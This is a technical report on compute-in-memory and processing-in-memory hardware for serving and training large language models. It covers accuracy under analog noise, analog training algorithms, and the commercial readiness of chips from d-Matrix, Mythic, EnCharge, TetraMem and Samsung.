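Samsung's test of LPDDR5X-PIM is more relevant, because the chips ran a language model. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung connected the memory to its own AI processor and ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, 8-bit inputs and a context of 320 tokens. Samsung then compared the results with those for ordinary LPDDR5X.

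| | Ordinary LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X-PIM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 12.3 s | 5.4 s | 2.28 times |
| Tokens per second | 27.0 | 81.3 | 3.01 times |

Samsung ran these tests itself, on working silicon. The gains are smaller than the eightfold increase in bandwidth because PIM speeds up only part of the work. If the work that takes up three-quarters of the time per token ran eight times faster and the rest ran at the same speed, the gain per token would be about threefold, which matches Samsung's result. The whole run improved less than the token rate, which suggests that about 2 seconds of it, probably spent processing the prompt, did not speed up.

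Samsung presents the product as a lower-power alternative to HBM, but the published results include no energy measurements. They also cover only a small model and a short context, which requires little attention work.

### Accuracy under analog noise

Energy savings are of little use if the model gives worse answers. In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM addressed this problem through further training with simulated noise, which took billions of tokens. Karfakis and Gupta tried to get similar results without retraining, by changing how the array represents each layer.

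One of the two parts of their method is to subtract the average input, μ, from every input before it reaches the array. The contribution of that average, Wμ, is always the same, so a digital circuit can add it back without exposing it to noise.

The other is a rotation, which mixes the values in a vector without changing its length. For example, one rotation turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. The largest value is now half as big, so an ADC can cover a narrower range in finer steps. Rotating the weights helps in the same way. A few large weights no longer force all the others into a small part of the conductance range, where noise matters more. With x for the input and R for the two rotations, the layer becomes

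Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ)(R_in (x − μ)) + Wμ

The array stores the matrix in the first pair of brackets, and digital circuits then reverse the output rotation. Without noise, the answer would be the same as before. The extra steps add less than 1% to the number of operations.

Karfakis and Gupta compared their method with IBM's on two small models, using the average score on four multiple-choice tests. Their simulated noise was slightly milder than IBM's, so they increased it by 10% to make the comparison fair.

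| Model | Without noise | Noisy, unmodified | Noisy, retrained by IBM | Noisy, transformed without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 82.1% | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.2% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

After IBM's retraining, the larger model still lost 2.4 percentage points and the smaller one 4.7. The losses also varied between tests, with retrained Phi-3-mini losing 1.3 points on easy science questions but 4.3 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

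A harsher simulation used resistive memory, 6-bit ADCs and weights that had drifted for a day. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 74.4% without noise and 27.0% with it, barely better than guessing. The transformation raised its score to 72.2%. Qwen3-8B also came within 4 points of its normal score with 6- or 8-bit ADCs, but the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost much more.

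These results are encouraging for large models, since both the noise in Feng and colleagues' KV caches and the errors here did less harm as models grew. But 14 billion parameters is 1/2,000 of the target size, and none of the models Karfakis and Gupta tested is a mixture of experts. Multiple-choice tests also require very little writing, while a model that reasons through thousands of tokens has many more chances to make a mistake and then build on it.

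All these accuracy results come from simulations, in which attention and the models' first and last layers stay digital. The language models run on real analog hardware have been much smaller. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration in which IBM researchers ran ALBERT, a compact language model from 2019, on a 14-nanometre analog chip.

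## Can large models be trained on it?

Nearly all the compute-in-memory hardware described so far runs models already trained on GPUs. Training on the arrays is much harder because the weights have to keep changing, and researchers have managed it only with small networks. The largest language model in these experiments has about 124 million parameters and exists only in simulation. Compute-in-memory could still lead developers to train larger models if it made them cheap enough to serve.

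### What training adds

A finished model needs only a forward pass, in which each layer multiplies its input x by its weights W. Training adds a backward pass and an update:

forward: y = Wx

backward: z = Wᵀδ

update: W ← W − η (δ ⊗ x)

Here δ is the error signal, which measures how the model's error would change if each output rose slightly, and η is the learning rate. In the earlier example, the matrix has 2 and 1 in its first row and 0 and 3 in its second, and the input is 4 and 5. Suppose the error signal at the two outputs is 1 and −2. The backward pass multiplies it by the transposed matrix, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 2 and 1 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −5. These two numbers go to the previous layer. An array can do this multiplication by running in reverse, with voltages applied to the output wires and currents read from the input wires, but it then needs drivers and converters on both sides.

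The update changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the weight's input and the error signal at its output. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first row becomes 1.96 and 0.95, and the second becomes 0.08 and 3.10. Every weight gets its own correction, and a matrix in Llama 3 8B has 59 million weights, so writing them one at a time would waste the array's speed.

In *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, Gokmen and Vlasov (2016) proposed a way to update a whole array at once. Their system turns each input and each error signal into a random train of pulses, with more pulses for larger numbers. Each pulse carries half the voltage needed to change a cell, so a cell changes by a small step only when pulses arrive on both its wires at the same time. If one wire pulses in 40% of the time slots and the other in 50%, the pulses coincide in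 about 20%, so the number of steps is proportional to the product of the input and the error signal. In simulation, ten time slots were enough for a small classifier of handwritten digits to match one trained the ordinary way.

Gokmen and Vlasov of IBM estimated that such a chip could train a network with a billion weights 30,000 times faster than the microprocessors of the day. They expected clusters of these chips to handle problems with trillions of parameters. But the estimates assumed a memory cell with properties that existing cells lacked. The cell needed at least 600 steps between its lowest and highest conductance, and its upward and downward steps had to match within 5%.

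### Where real cells fall short

Uneven steps do more damage than one might expect, because they pull weights in a consistent direction. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, wrote the update that a real cell makes as

w ← w − η Δw F(w) − η |Δw| G(w)

where Δw is the gradient, F is the average size of the upward and downward steps, and G is half the difference between them. The last term contains the size of the gradient but not its sign, so it pushes the weight the same way whatever the data call for.

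When the weight in the simulated cell is 0, a step changes it by 0.001 in either direction. At a weight of 0.3, an upward step is only 0.0005 and a downward step is 0.0015. If 0.3 is the best value, different training examples will push the weight up and down about equally often, and each pair of opposite steps will lower it by 0.001. The weight therefore drifts towards 0, the symmetric point, where upward and downward steps are equal. With these cells, the digit classifier got about 15% of test images wrong, compared with 2% in ordinary training.

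Many updates are also smaller than one step. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that resistive memory usually offers only about 4 bits, or 16 levels, per cell, while earlier studies found that training needs at least 8 bits. If 16 steps cover weights from −0.6 to 0.6, each step is 0.075. An update of 0.001 then has a 1-in-75 chance of causing a full step, which is 75 times too large, so the updates are right on average but very noisy.

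Repeated writes also wear out the cells. Published ratings for phase-change and resistive cells mostly range from 100,000 to 100 million writes. The number of writes in a training run depends on how often the system updates the cells. The table uses Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens and assumes two batch sizes. In the last row, each expert processes one token in 48.

| When each cell gets a write | Writes per cell over the run |
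|---|---|
| Once per batch of 100 million tokens | 155,000 |
| Once per batch of 10 million tokens | 1.55 million |
| Once per token that reaches its expert | about 320 billion |

Durable cells could survive training if they were written once per batch. Gokmen and Vlasov's digit classifier was updated after every image. Updating a large model after every token could exceed even the most optimistic endurance rating of around 10 billion writes, although many tokens would not trigger a write in a given cell.

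Small pulses may wear a cell less than the full writes that manufacturers count. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026), Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues applied 1.5 million pulses of 0.9 volts to four resistive cells, which still responded gradually at the end. The result is promising, but the sample was very small, and the test included only about 300 full resets because they had to return the cells to a high conductance after every 5,000 pulses.

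### Tiki-Taka and its successors

Gokmen and Haensch's remedy for uneven steps, an algorithm called Tiki-Taka, uses two arrays for each weight matrix. Array A collects recent gradients and array C holds most of what the network has learned. Before training, the system sends alternating up and down pulses until every cell settles at its symmetric point, and then stores that conductance in a reference cell, so that the symmetric point counts as zero. Training then repeats these steps:

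1. Run the forward and backward passes with the combined weights, γA + C, where γ is a fixed scaling factor.
2. Update only A, using coincident pulses.
3. After one or more examples, read a single column of A.
4. Change the same column of C in proportion to the values read, and move on to the next column.

Uneven steps still pull A towards zero, but a zero in A means only that C needs no further change. A consistent gradient pushes A far enough from zero that A's value usually has the right sign, even if it is too small. C changes rarely, so its uneven steps matter much less. In simulation with the same uneven cells, Tiki-Taka brought the digit classifier's error from 15% back down to about 2%.

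The method depends on finding each cell's symmetric point accurately. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated this calibration on an array of 512 by 512 cells and found that reducing the error to 1% took more than 2,000 pulses. The number of pulses is inversely proportional to the step size, so cells with finer steps, which are better for training, take longer to calibrate.

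An alternative is to estimate the symmetric point during training, as Rasch and colleagues proposed in 2024 with an algorithm called AGAD. Xiao and colleagues credit AGAD with strong results but point out that it lacks a mathematical guarantee. Their own algorithm, E-RIDER, trained more accurately in their simulations. It uses chopping, which periodically reverses the sign of the signal. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and a calibration error adds 0.1. The normal reading is 0.4, and the reversed reading is −0.2, which becomes 0.2 when the system flips it back. Averaging 0.4 and 0.2 cancels the error and gives 0.3.

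Xiao and colleagues also prove that the basic version of their method converges, but the proof assumes an error function shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The error functions of large neural networks do not have this shape, so the simulations are more relevant to them than the proof.

Li and colleagues addressed coarse steps by spreading each weight over several arrays. If the first array has steps of 0.075 and the second counts for a sixteenth as much, the second has effective steps of about 0.005. A third array, scaled down by the same factor again, would have steps of about 0.0003. Each array is trained to correct the error left by the ones before it. They simulated this with ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, keeping the earlier layers digital.

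| Training method | Accuracy with 4 levels per cell | With 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tiki-Taka, original | 9.8% | 26.7% |
| Tiki-Taka, second version | 11.3% | 65.2% |
| Four arrays per weight | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| Eight arrays per weight | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| One array, with gradients calculated digitally | 70.3% | 73.2% |

Using eight arrays nearly closes the gap with digital gradients, but it takes eight times the capacity. The 28-trillion-parameter target would need room for 224 trillion weights, which reduces the density advantage expected of non-volatile arrays.

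### Keeping the gradients digital

The last row of the table is for mixed-precision training, in which the arrays do the forward and backward multiplications and digital circuits do the rest. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to language models.

They argue that gradients need digital precision because they are small differences between large numbers. If one example contributes +10.0 to a gradient and another contributes −9.9, the total is 0.1, and a 1% rounding error in either contribution is about as large as that total. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a small, fully digital language model on Shakespeare. Storing its weights or activations in 8 bits did almost no harm, but storing its gradients in 8 bits badly impaired training.

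In their system, a digital optimiser computes how much each weight should change and adds that amount to a running total. The system sends a pulse to the cell only when the total reaches a full step. If a step is 0.01 and the optimiser computes a change of 0.004 three times, the total reaches 0.012, so the cell gets one pulse and 0.002 remains. This handles updates smaller than one step and reduces wear. It also lets the system use Adam, whereas earlier analog methods used simpler optimisers. The system does not check whether the pulse had the intended effect. The next forward pass uses whatever conductance resulted, so later gradients can make up for moderate errors.

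Wu and colleagues simulated training at five model sizes, from 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a public collection of text from web pages. Without their adjustments to the converters and to the way weights map onto conductances, the models learned almost nothing. The loss stayed near 10.8, the score of a model that gives every token the same probability. With the adjustments, the loss was about 0.26 to 0.32 higher than in digital training at the three sizes where they compared the two. At the largest of the three, it was 4.87, compared with 4.55 in digital training.

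The loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate for analog training (in proportion to N^−0.231, where N is the number of parameters) as for digital training (N^−0.238). This suggests the gap between the two does not widen quickly as models grow, but each result comes from a single run, and the target model is more than 200,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

Another weakness is that the simulation uses electrochemical cells (ECRAM), which change conductance as ions move in and out of a channel. Li and colleagues note that such cells can have thousands of levels but are unstable and hard to combine with standard chip manufacturing. The simulation also assumes 16-bit converters at the input and 9-bit ones at the output. Wu and colleagues did not model the energy or area of these converters and do not claim the hardware would be more efficient than a GPU.

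Researchers disagree about whether mixed-precision training gives up too much of the benefit of analog hardware. Xiao and colleagues say the digital work compromises the hardware's energy and speed advantages, and Li and colleagues estimate that their own updates are over 30 times faster. For language models, Wu and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because the other two papers mostly tested image classifiers. The two sides overlap, since Gokmen and several researchers at Cornell worked on all three papers.

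Mixed-precision training would also leave most of the memory problem unsolved. Training state usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, and the arrays could replace at most the 6 that hold two copies of the weights. Gradients and Adam's statistics take up the other 10, or 280 terabytes for the 28-trillion-parameter target, and the running totals need additional memory. The arrays wouldn't save much energy on reading weights either, because each read in training already serves thousands of tokens.

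### The largest networks trained so far

Renaudineau and colleagues trained classifiers on physical hardware using up to 8,064 resistive cells, or about 4,000 weights at two cells per weight. The task was to tell four species of bear apart, and a conventional network running in software first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers.

They avoided the backward pass by using variants of Forward-Forward, an algorithm in which each layer learns from its own objective using only forward passes. They also avoided upward steps by lowering the conductance of a weight's negative cell to raise the weight and that of its positive cell to lower it. The two forward-only methods classified 89.5% and 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same cells, a difference too small to be meaningful over five runs. The trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month.

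The cells physically stored and changed the weights in these tests, but software did the multiplications, using conductances measured from the array. In a simpler test with one layer, the array did the multiplications while software still calculated the gradients, and accuracy averaged 69.5%.

Wu and colleagues cite a larger physical experiment from 2015, in which Burr and colleagues used phase-change memory for a network with 165,000 connections. The target is about 170 million times larger. The backward pass has proved especially difficult to perform in hardware. Renaudineau and colleagues found only one demonstration of it, which used six cells to learn XOR, a logic function with two inputs.

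| Network | Evidence | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Bear classifier, Renaudineau and colleagues | Physical cells, software multiplication | 4,000 weights |
| Phase-change network, 2015 | Physical cells | 165,000 weights |
| Digit classifier, Gokmen and Haensch | Simulation | 235,000 weights |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 2020 | Simulation | 34 million weights |
| Language model, Wu and colleagues | Simulation | 124 million weights |

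### Digital arrays, DRAM and fine-tuning

SRAM and DRAM do not have uneven steps or wear out after a few million writes, so they avoid the main problems of analog training. However, processing in DRAM does too little arithmetic per second. The target's training state of about 450 terabytes would fill 28,000 of Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM packages, which together would perform about as many operations per second as 15 Nvidia B200 GPUs. A training run the size of Kimi K2's would take them about 17 months at full speed. Even this assumes 4-bit weights, and training normally uses more bits. The optimiser might suit such chips better, since it reads and writes a lot of memory but does little arithmetic.

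SRAM arrays look more promising for the multiplications, since training reuses each loaded weight many times. But the training state would still be held in ordinary memory, and any saving would come from cheaper arithmetic. That could let a developer do more training on the same budget, but it wouldn't relieve the shortage of memory. EnCharge, whose SRAM chips are for inference, treats training as a distant goal. Gopalakrishnan lists extending analog computing to training among the tasks for the next ten years.

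Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular task, is easier because most weights can stay fixed. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave a weight matrix unchanged and train two thin matrices, whose product they add to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical pair has about 66,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the original. *PRIMAL* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chip for such models, with the weights divided between resistive memory and SRAM as in the group's CHIPSMORE design. The group simulated the chip only for inference, so a GPU would still have to train the thin matrices.

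*Heterogeneous Compute-in-Memory Fabrics for Efficient, Scalable Edge Inference and Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) describes a design that would do the fine-tuning itself. It keeps the original weights in resistive memory and the changes in embedded DRAM, which tolerates unlimited rewriting. To avoid a backward pass, it nudges all the weights in a random direction, calculates how the error changes, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Testing one random direction gives little information about a network with trillions of weights, so the method is better suited to small adjustments than to training from scratch, and neither design makes the underlying model larger.

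### Training on GPUs and serving from arrays

That leaves the indirect route, in which a developer trains a model on GPUs and serves it from compute-in-memory arrays. Serving costs influence model size. Erdil gave them as one reason the leading models shrank after GPT-4, so a large fall in those costs could lead developers to build larger ones.

The developer's decision depends on the extra cost of the larger model. Suppose, for illustration, that serving a model over its lifetime costs $1 billion and serving a larger one costs $3 billion. The larger model has to bring in an extra $2 billion, plus any extra training cost. If arrays cut both serving bills by two-thirds, the difference falls to about $670 million, and more developers would find the larger model worthwhile. They could also keep the smaller model and spend the savings on letting it reason for longer.

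For compute-in-memory to lead to models ten times larger, the arrays have to lower the cost of the whole service, including attention and the price of the chips, at the batch sizes a busy data centre uses. The saving also has to grow with total parameters, or it will make small models cheaper by as much as large ones. Dense non-volatile arrays could meet that condition, because their main attraction is cheap storage for idle experts. The developer still needs enough GPUs, memory and text to train the model.

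Each new model also requires rewriting the arrays. Writing finished weights is much easier than training because the system can check and correct each cell. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) reports more than 32 distinguishable levels in resistive cells programmed this way.

Writing the weights takes negligible energy. At 100 picojoules per bit, writing 28 trillion 4-bit weights once takes about 11 kilojoules, and 30 attempts per weight would take less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. Wear is not a concern either, since writing a new model every week for five years, with 30 pulses per cell each time, comes to 7,800 pulses per cell.

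The time it takes to set the cells is a bigger nuisance. Each tile in the IBM and Micron flash macro has about 25 million cells, which the chip sets one by one. If each cell took 100 microseconds on average, a tile would take 42 minutes. A data centre could in principle set all its tiles at the same time, so an operator could install a new model every few weeks by taking some machines out of service at a time.

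Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers resembles serving a model to users, so fast compute-in-memory arrays could help with this part of training. But the weights change after every round, perhaps every few minutes. SRAM or DRAM arrays could be updated that often, but flash arrays could not.

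Developers must also adapt each new model to the noise in analog arrays. IBM's method does this by retraining the full model. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes a way to avoid that retraining. If such methods work for models with trillions of parameters, adaptation would add little to the cost of a large training run.

GPU owners can also use the same chips for training one month and serving the next. Inference arrays can only serve, and those bought for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would hold only a tenth of its 28-trillion-parameter successor. The developer has to choose the successor's size months before anyone uses it, so if the plan depends on arrays to make serving cheap, the developer needs to be confident before training starts that a manufacturer can deliver them in time.

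## How close the hardware is to data-centre use

The compute-in-memory chip closest to wide use in data centres is Corsair, a digital SRAM chip from d-Matrix that entered full production in June 2026. The analog chips on sale are for cameras, drones and cars, and each holds less than a ten-thousandth of the weights in a trillion-parameter model. Samsung's DRAM with built-in arithmetic has run a small language model but still needs a large customer.

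A new chip usually starts in a laboratory, where researchers show that the idea works. A company then sends a commercial design to a factory, a step called tape-out, and gives samples to possible customers. If they like the samples, the chip goes on sale. Some designs eventually reach deployment at scale, with thousands of chips in daily use. Companies announce each step with similar enthusiasm, so it helps to check which one a chip has reached.

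### Digital chips

In June, d-Matrix (2026) said it was about to ship Corsair in volume to large cloud companies, smaller AI cloud providers and leading AI developers, but did not name them. A month later, d-Matrix (2026) named Parasail, a cloud company that runs models for start-ups. Parasail plans to combine Nvidia hardware with d-Matrix's chips to generate tokens ten times faster. The tenfold figure comes from the companies and applies to the combined system, not to Corsair alone.

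d-Matrix sells Corsair as a partner for GPUs, which handle prefill while Corsair handles decode. Customers can buy single cards, servers or whole air-cooled racks. The chips come from an established TSMC process, and d-Matrix says it has secured several years of supply. That makes Corsair a product on sale. An announcement that volume shipments are about to begin does not show how many chips are in use.

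The company's next chip, Raptor, is instead a near-memory design, with the weights stored in one die and the main processor in another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the processor die is bonded on top of a custom DRAM die, with 32 gigabytes on each card and a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second. The company that has gone furthest in selling compute-in-memory to data centres has therefore chosen Ma and Patterson's recommended approach for its next product.

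d-Matrix says Raptor will run Kimi K3 at 988 tokens per second for each user, with a context of a million tokens. This is a projection based on early silicon. Kimi K3's weights would fill 44 Raptor cards at 4 bits each, before any space for the KV cache. The company does have a measured figure for moving data between the two dies, 0.37 picojoules per bit, compared with roughly 2.4 for moving it into the base of an HBM4 stack. At full speed, that connection still uses 296 of the package's 422 watts.

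d-Matrix expects to finish the final design stage of its Raptor chip by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Chip startup d-Matrix to use Nvidia chip-linking tech in AI servers*. The chip will plug into Nvidia's racks, and d-Matrix expects the combined systems to be available in 2027. Microsoft has backed the company since 2023, and it raised $450 million in 2025 at a $2 billion valuation. It was still introducing the chip at a supercomputing conference in November 2026, according to Knight (2026) in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*.

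Other digital chips are further from this market. GSI Technology's APU is a commercial product, but in a test by Zhang and colleagues it searched documents while a GPU ran the language model. The Dutch company Axelera AI sells digital SRAM chips mainly for analysing video, which needs much smaller models than a chatbot does.

### Mythic's near-failure and return

Mythic has the longest commercial record of the analog companies, and it nearly went out of business. It raised $70 million in May 2021 from investors led by BlackRock and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and offered a card with up to 1.28 billion weights, according to Vision Systems Design. The card held 16 of its M1076 chips.

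By November 2022, Mythic had raised $165.2 million and apparently spent it all. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) quotes Mythic's head of engineering, Ty Garibay, who wrote that the company "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue". Four months later, Mythic (2023) announced a $13 million rescue and a new chief executive, Dave Fick. FinSMEs reported at the time that the M1076 was already shipping to customers such as the defence company Lockheed Martin. That is consistent with Garibay's account if the early shipments were small or mainly for evaluation.

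Mythic then raised $125 million under another chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive business (Mythic, 2025). The published rounds add up to about $303 million, although SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) gives the total only as more than $175 million.

Honda and Lockheed Martin both invested in the 2025 round. Honda also plans to develop a car chip with Mythic, and the two companies expect to test prototypes in vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s (Honda, 2026). Neither investor is buying chips to run large language models in a data centre, and an investor's interest in a start-up is weaker evidence of demand than a large order from an unconnected buyer.

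Mythic's current product, now called the M1, stores up to 80 million weights. Its successor, Vanguard, is due in 2027 and combines an analog die with a digital one. Mythic lists 30 million computing cells and 4,096 ADCs for the analog die. It bought Videantis, a German processor designer, to strengthen the digital side (Mythic, 2026). Ozcelik told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that analog arrays can do the matrix multiplications, which he puts at 95% of the problem, but that digital hardware has to do the remaining 5% without wasting the energy the arrays save.

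Mythic's chips are far from supporting its claims about large models. The company says that 1,024 or more of its chiplets would make a language-model engine for businesses. If each chiplet has one Vanguard analog die and each cell holds one weight, 1,024 chiplets would hold about 31 billion weights. Holding a trillion weights would take about 33,000 chiplets.

Mythic also says that in internal benchmarks on trillion-parameter models, its hardware processes up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs, at a cost of 4 cents per million tokens. A trillion-parameter model would fill 12,500 M1 chips, so these benchmarks are probably calculations or simulations of future hardware.

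Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) associates the claimed efficiency of 120 TOPS/W with Mythic's next generation, which will use flash cells licensed from Microchip's subsidiary. Mythic's current product, the M1, performs 25 trillion operations per second on 3 to 4 watts, or about 6 to 8 TOPS/W. Mythic therefore has to improve efficiency at least fourteenfold to reach the claimed figure.

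### EnCharge, TetraMem and the laboratories

EnCharge announced the EN100 chip in May 2025. In November 2026, Peddie found no shipment date, price, named customer or language-model benchmark for it, and classed it as "pre-volume" (*EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, 2026). EnCharge had filled its first early-access programme and opened a second, so the chip is at the sample stage. The company has raised more than $144 million.

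A single EN100 has 32 gigabytes of memory, and a card with four of them has 128. Four such cards could store a trillion 4-bit weights with 12 gigabytes to spare, and no other analog product comes close to that capacity. But the weights would be in ordinary DRAM, and Peddie calculates that the DRAM's bandwidth limits a four-chip card to about 8 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. EnCharge is aiming at markets outside data centres, namely factories, shops, logistics and defence.

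EnCharge's chief executive, Verma, cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication in published chips, while the specifications of the EN100, a full product, work out at about 24 TOPS/W. Peddie attributes the difference to data movement, memory and control, which add to the power used by the arrays.

TetraMem, another American start-up, stores weights in resistive memory. According to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026), the company's MLX200 chip had passed initial tests by May 2026, and evaluation samples were expected in the second half of the year. TetraMem designed the chip for voice processing, wearable devices and always-on sensors.

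Its successor, the MLX300, reached tape-out in October 2026. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports design targets of up to 64 million 4-bit weights, or 32 megabytes, per chip and an efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS/W. TetraMem lists "small language models" among the uses, but they would have to be very small to fit on one chip.

In July 2026, TetraMem and SK hynix announced that they had completed a joint research project in which they built a chip for depthwise convolution, an operation common in compact image-recognition networks. SK hynix's involvement is significant because it could manufacture a successful design in volume, but the companies announced no product, only a research paper and further discussions. In *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, Shilov (2026) found the energy results promising but wrote that the researchers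 had not demonstrated the chip's full potential.

Peking University's chip, also announced in July, is a laboratory device that reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports its developers' claim that this is 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100. *Science* published the work after peer review, but a speed advantage on one medical task is weak evidence of how the chip would perform on language models.

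Researchers who want to experiment with resistive memory can at least get hardware more easily. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) describes a board that the memory company Weebit Nano has built for them, which comes with sample code.

### DRAM with built-in arithmetic

Samsung showed a proof of concept for HBM with built-in processors in 2021. Five years later it presented LPDDR5X-PIM, its first low-power DRAM product with built-in processors. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung is aiming it at servers, phones and personal computers. Samsung's main argument for it is cost, since by Samsung's figures HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

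The largest model in Samsung's published test was Llama 3.1 8B, and a trillion-parameter model is 125 times as large. It would fit in 63 of the 16-gigabyte packages at 8 bits per weight, or in 32 packages at 4 bits, so capacity is a much smaller obstacle for Samsung than for the makers of analog chips. But the test used an edge processor and did not show many packages working together on one model.

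JEDEC, which sets memory industry standards, is finalising a version of the technology for the next generation, LPDDR6. ServeTheHome considers this a big step from research towards a shipping product. Until a large customer commits to it, LPDDR5X-PIM is somewhere between a sample and a product with an established market.

SK hynix's AiM and UPMEM's general-purpose processors in DRAM have also existed for years. Khan and colleagues covered both in a 2023 survey and found that companies had brought several memory-centred designs to market but had yet to make "substantial inroads" there.

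### How far each is from a trillion parameters

The table shows how many devices it would take to store a trillion weights, held in the computing arrays for the analog chips from Mythic and TetraMem and as 4-bit values in DRAM for the others. The capacities are the companies' own figures, and the last column does not include memory for KV caches.

| Device | Stage in late 2026 | Weights it can hold | Public evidence on models | Devices for a trillion weights |
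|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1 | On sale | 80 million | Object detection | 12,500 |
| Mythic Vanguard, one analog die | Due in 2027 | Up to 30 million | Internal benchmarks only | 33,000 |
| TetraMem MLX300 | Taped out | 64 million | Design targets only | 15,600 |
| EnCharge EN100, four-chip card | Early access | 256 billion | No language-model benchmark | 4 |
| Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM package | Sample or early product | 32 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, measured by Samsung | 32 |
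| d-Matrix Raptor card | Due in 2027 | 64 billion | Kimi K3, projected | 16 |

The three devices with enough capacity to be practical all store the weights in DRAM. In two of them, the weights have to leave the DRAM die before the chip can use them. Samsung's chip comes closest to compute-in-memory with enough room for a large model.

### Software

In 2023, Khan and colleagues thought the lack of software was probably the main obstacle. They quoted Meta engineers who had studied processing in memory (PIM) for the company's own work and had concluded, "Perhaps the biggest challenge of PIM is its programmability."

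A developer who writes a model in PyTorch, the usual programming framework, can run it on an Nvidia GPU with little thought about where each number is stored. The compiler for a weight-stationary chip must place every weight, assign some operations to digital circuits, and schedule calculations so that too many don't need the same converter at once. Poor choices can waste most of the hardware's speed, as Zhang and colleagues found with GSI's chip.

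Analog chips may also require changes to the model. ITPro's *Mythic launches power-sipping AI chip* reported that developers would have to retrain their networks for the M1076 and then compile them for its architecture.

Mythic replies that its development kit now accepts models from PyTorch and TensorFlow and converts them. Ozcelik told Harold that the company had put much more effort into software since he joined about two years earlier. Videantis also has experience, including software for a rear-view camera system that runs in more than 30 million cars. Its managing director, Carsten Reuter, said the company hides the unusual hardware from customers by supplying optimised functions and making many setup decisions for them.

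Having the chipmaker's engineers tune each model by hand works well for a car camera, which may run much the same network for years. An AI cloud company has to support new models within days of their release, and the designs keep changing. Moonshot, for instance, raised the ratio of total to active experts between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. If every new model needs hand-tuning, customers will have to wait for the engineers to finish.

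EnCharge says programmers can treat its chip like a GPU, which is plausible because its arrays are not weight-stationary. Peddie still advises software companies to test the claim on their own models, since lower numerical precision can make a model less accurate. Samsung offers a simulator and programming tools, but software still has to decide which calculations to send to the memory.

### A second supplier

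Large buyers like to have more than one supplier for a part, so that a factory problem or a price rise at one company does not stop their plans. They can usually buy standard DRAM from several makers. If the memory also does part of the computing, a buyer who adapts its software to one company's design may find it hard to switch. ServeTheHome argues that this would give memory makers more leverage over their customers, and that buyers will need a standard that a second manufacturer can follow. The JEDEC work could provide one for LPDDR6 if another company decides to make compatible chips.

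No such standard covers the analog chips. Mythic's *Manufacturing & Supply Chain* presents the difficulty of copying its design as an advantage, saying that competitors might replicate individual components but that "the complete platform cannot be reproduced". That may appeal to investors, but it worries buyers who want a second supplier, especially since Mythic ran out of money in 2022.

Mythic says its parts come from mature sources. It uses a 28-nanometre flash process at GlobalFoundries and says the industry has shipped 150 billion units of the memory cells used in its chips. This lowers the risk of a manufacturing failure, but a customer would still depend on one company for the chip and its software.

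d-Matrix depends on a custom DRAM die for Raptor, and it has not said who makes it. Tom's Hardware points out that only three companies make the most advanced DRAM in volume, and that all three are busy with HBM4, which is effectively sold out through 2026. A small customer with an unusual design may struggle to get factory time. d-Matrix's assurance about several years of secured supply was for Corsair, which uses a standard logic process.

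### Capacity, testing and yield

Computing circuits leave less room for weights. Mythic's Vanguard, for example, has an analog-to-digital converter for about every 7,300 cells. Near-memory designs can also give up capacity to gain bandwidth. A Raptor card has 32 gigabytes of memory, one-ninth as much as an Nvidia Rubin GPU, but can read its memory more than four times as fast. Storing the weights of a 28-trillion-parameter model would take about 438 Raptor cards or 49 Rubin GPUs.

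Manufacturers must also be able to find and repair faults cheaply. They test ordinary memory by writing bits and reading them back. An analog array needs a more demanding test, because each cell has to hold one of many conductances accurately and each converter has to measure the total correctly.

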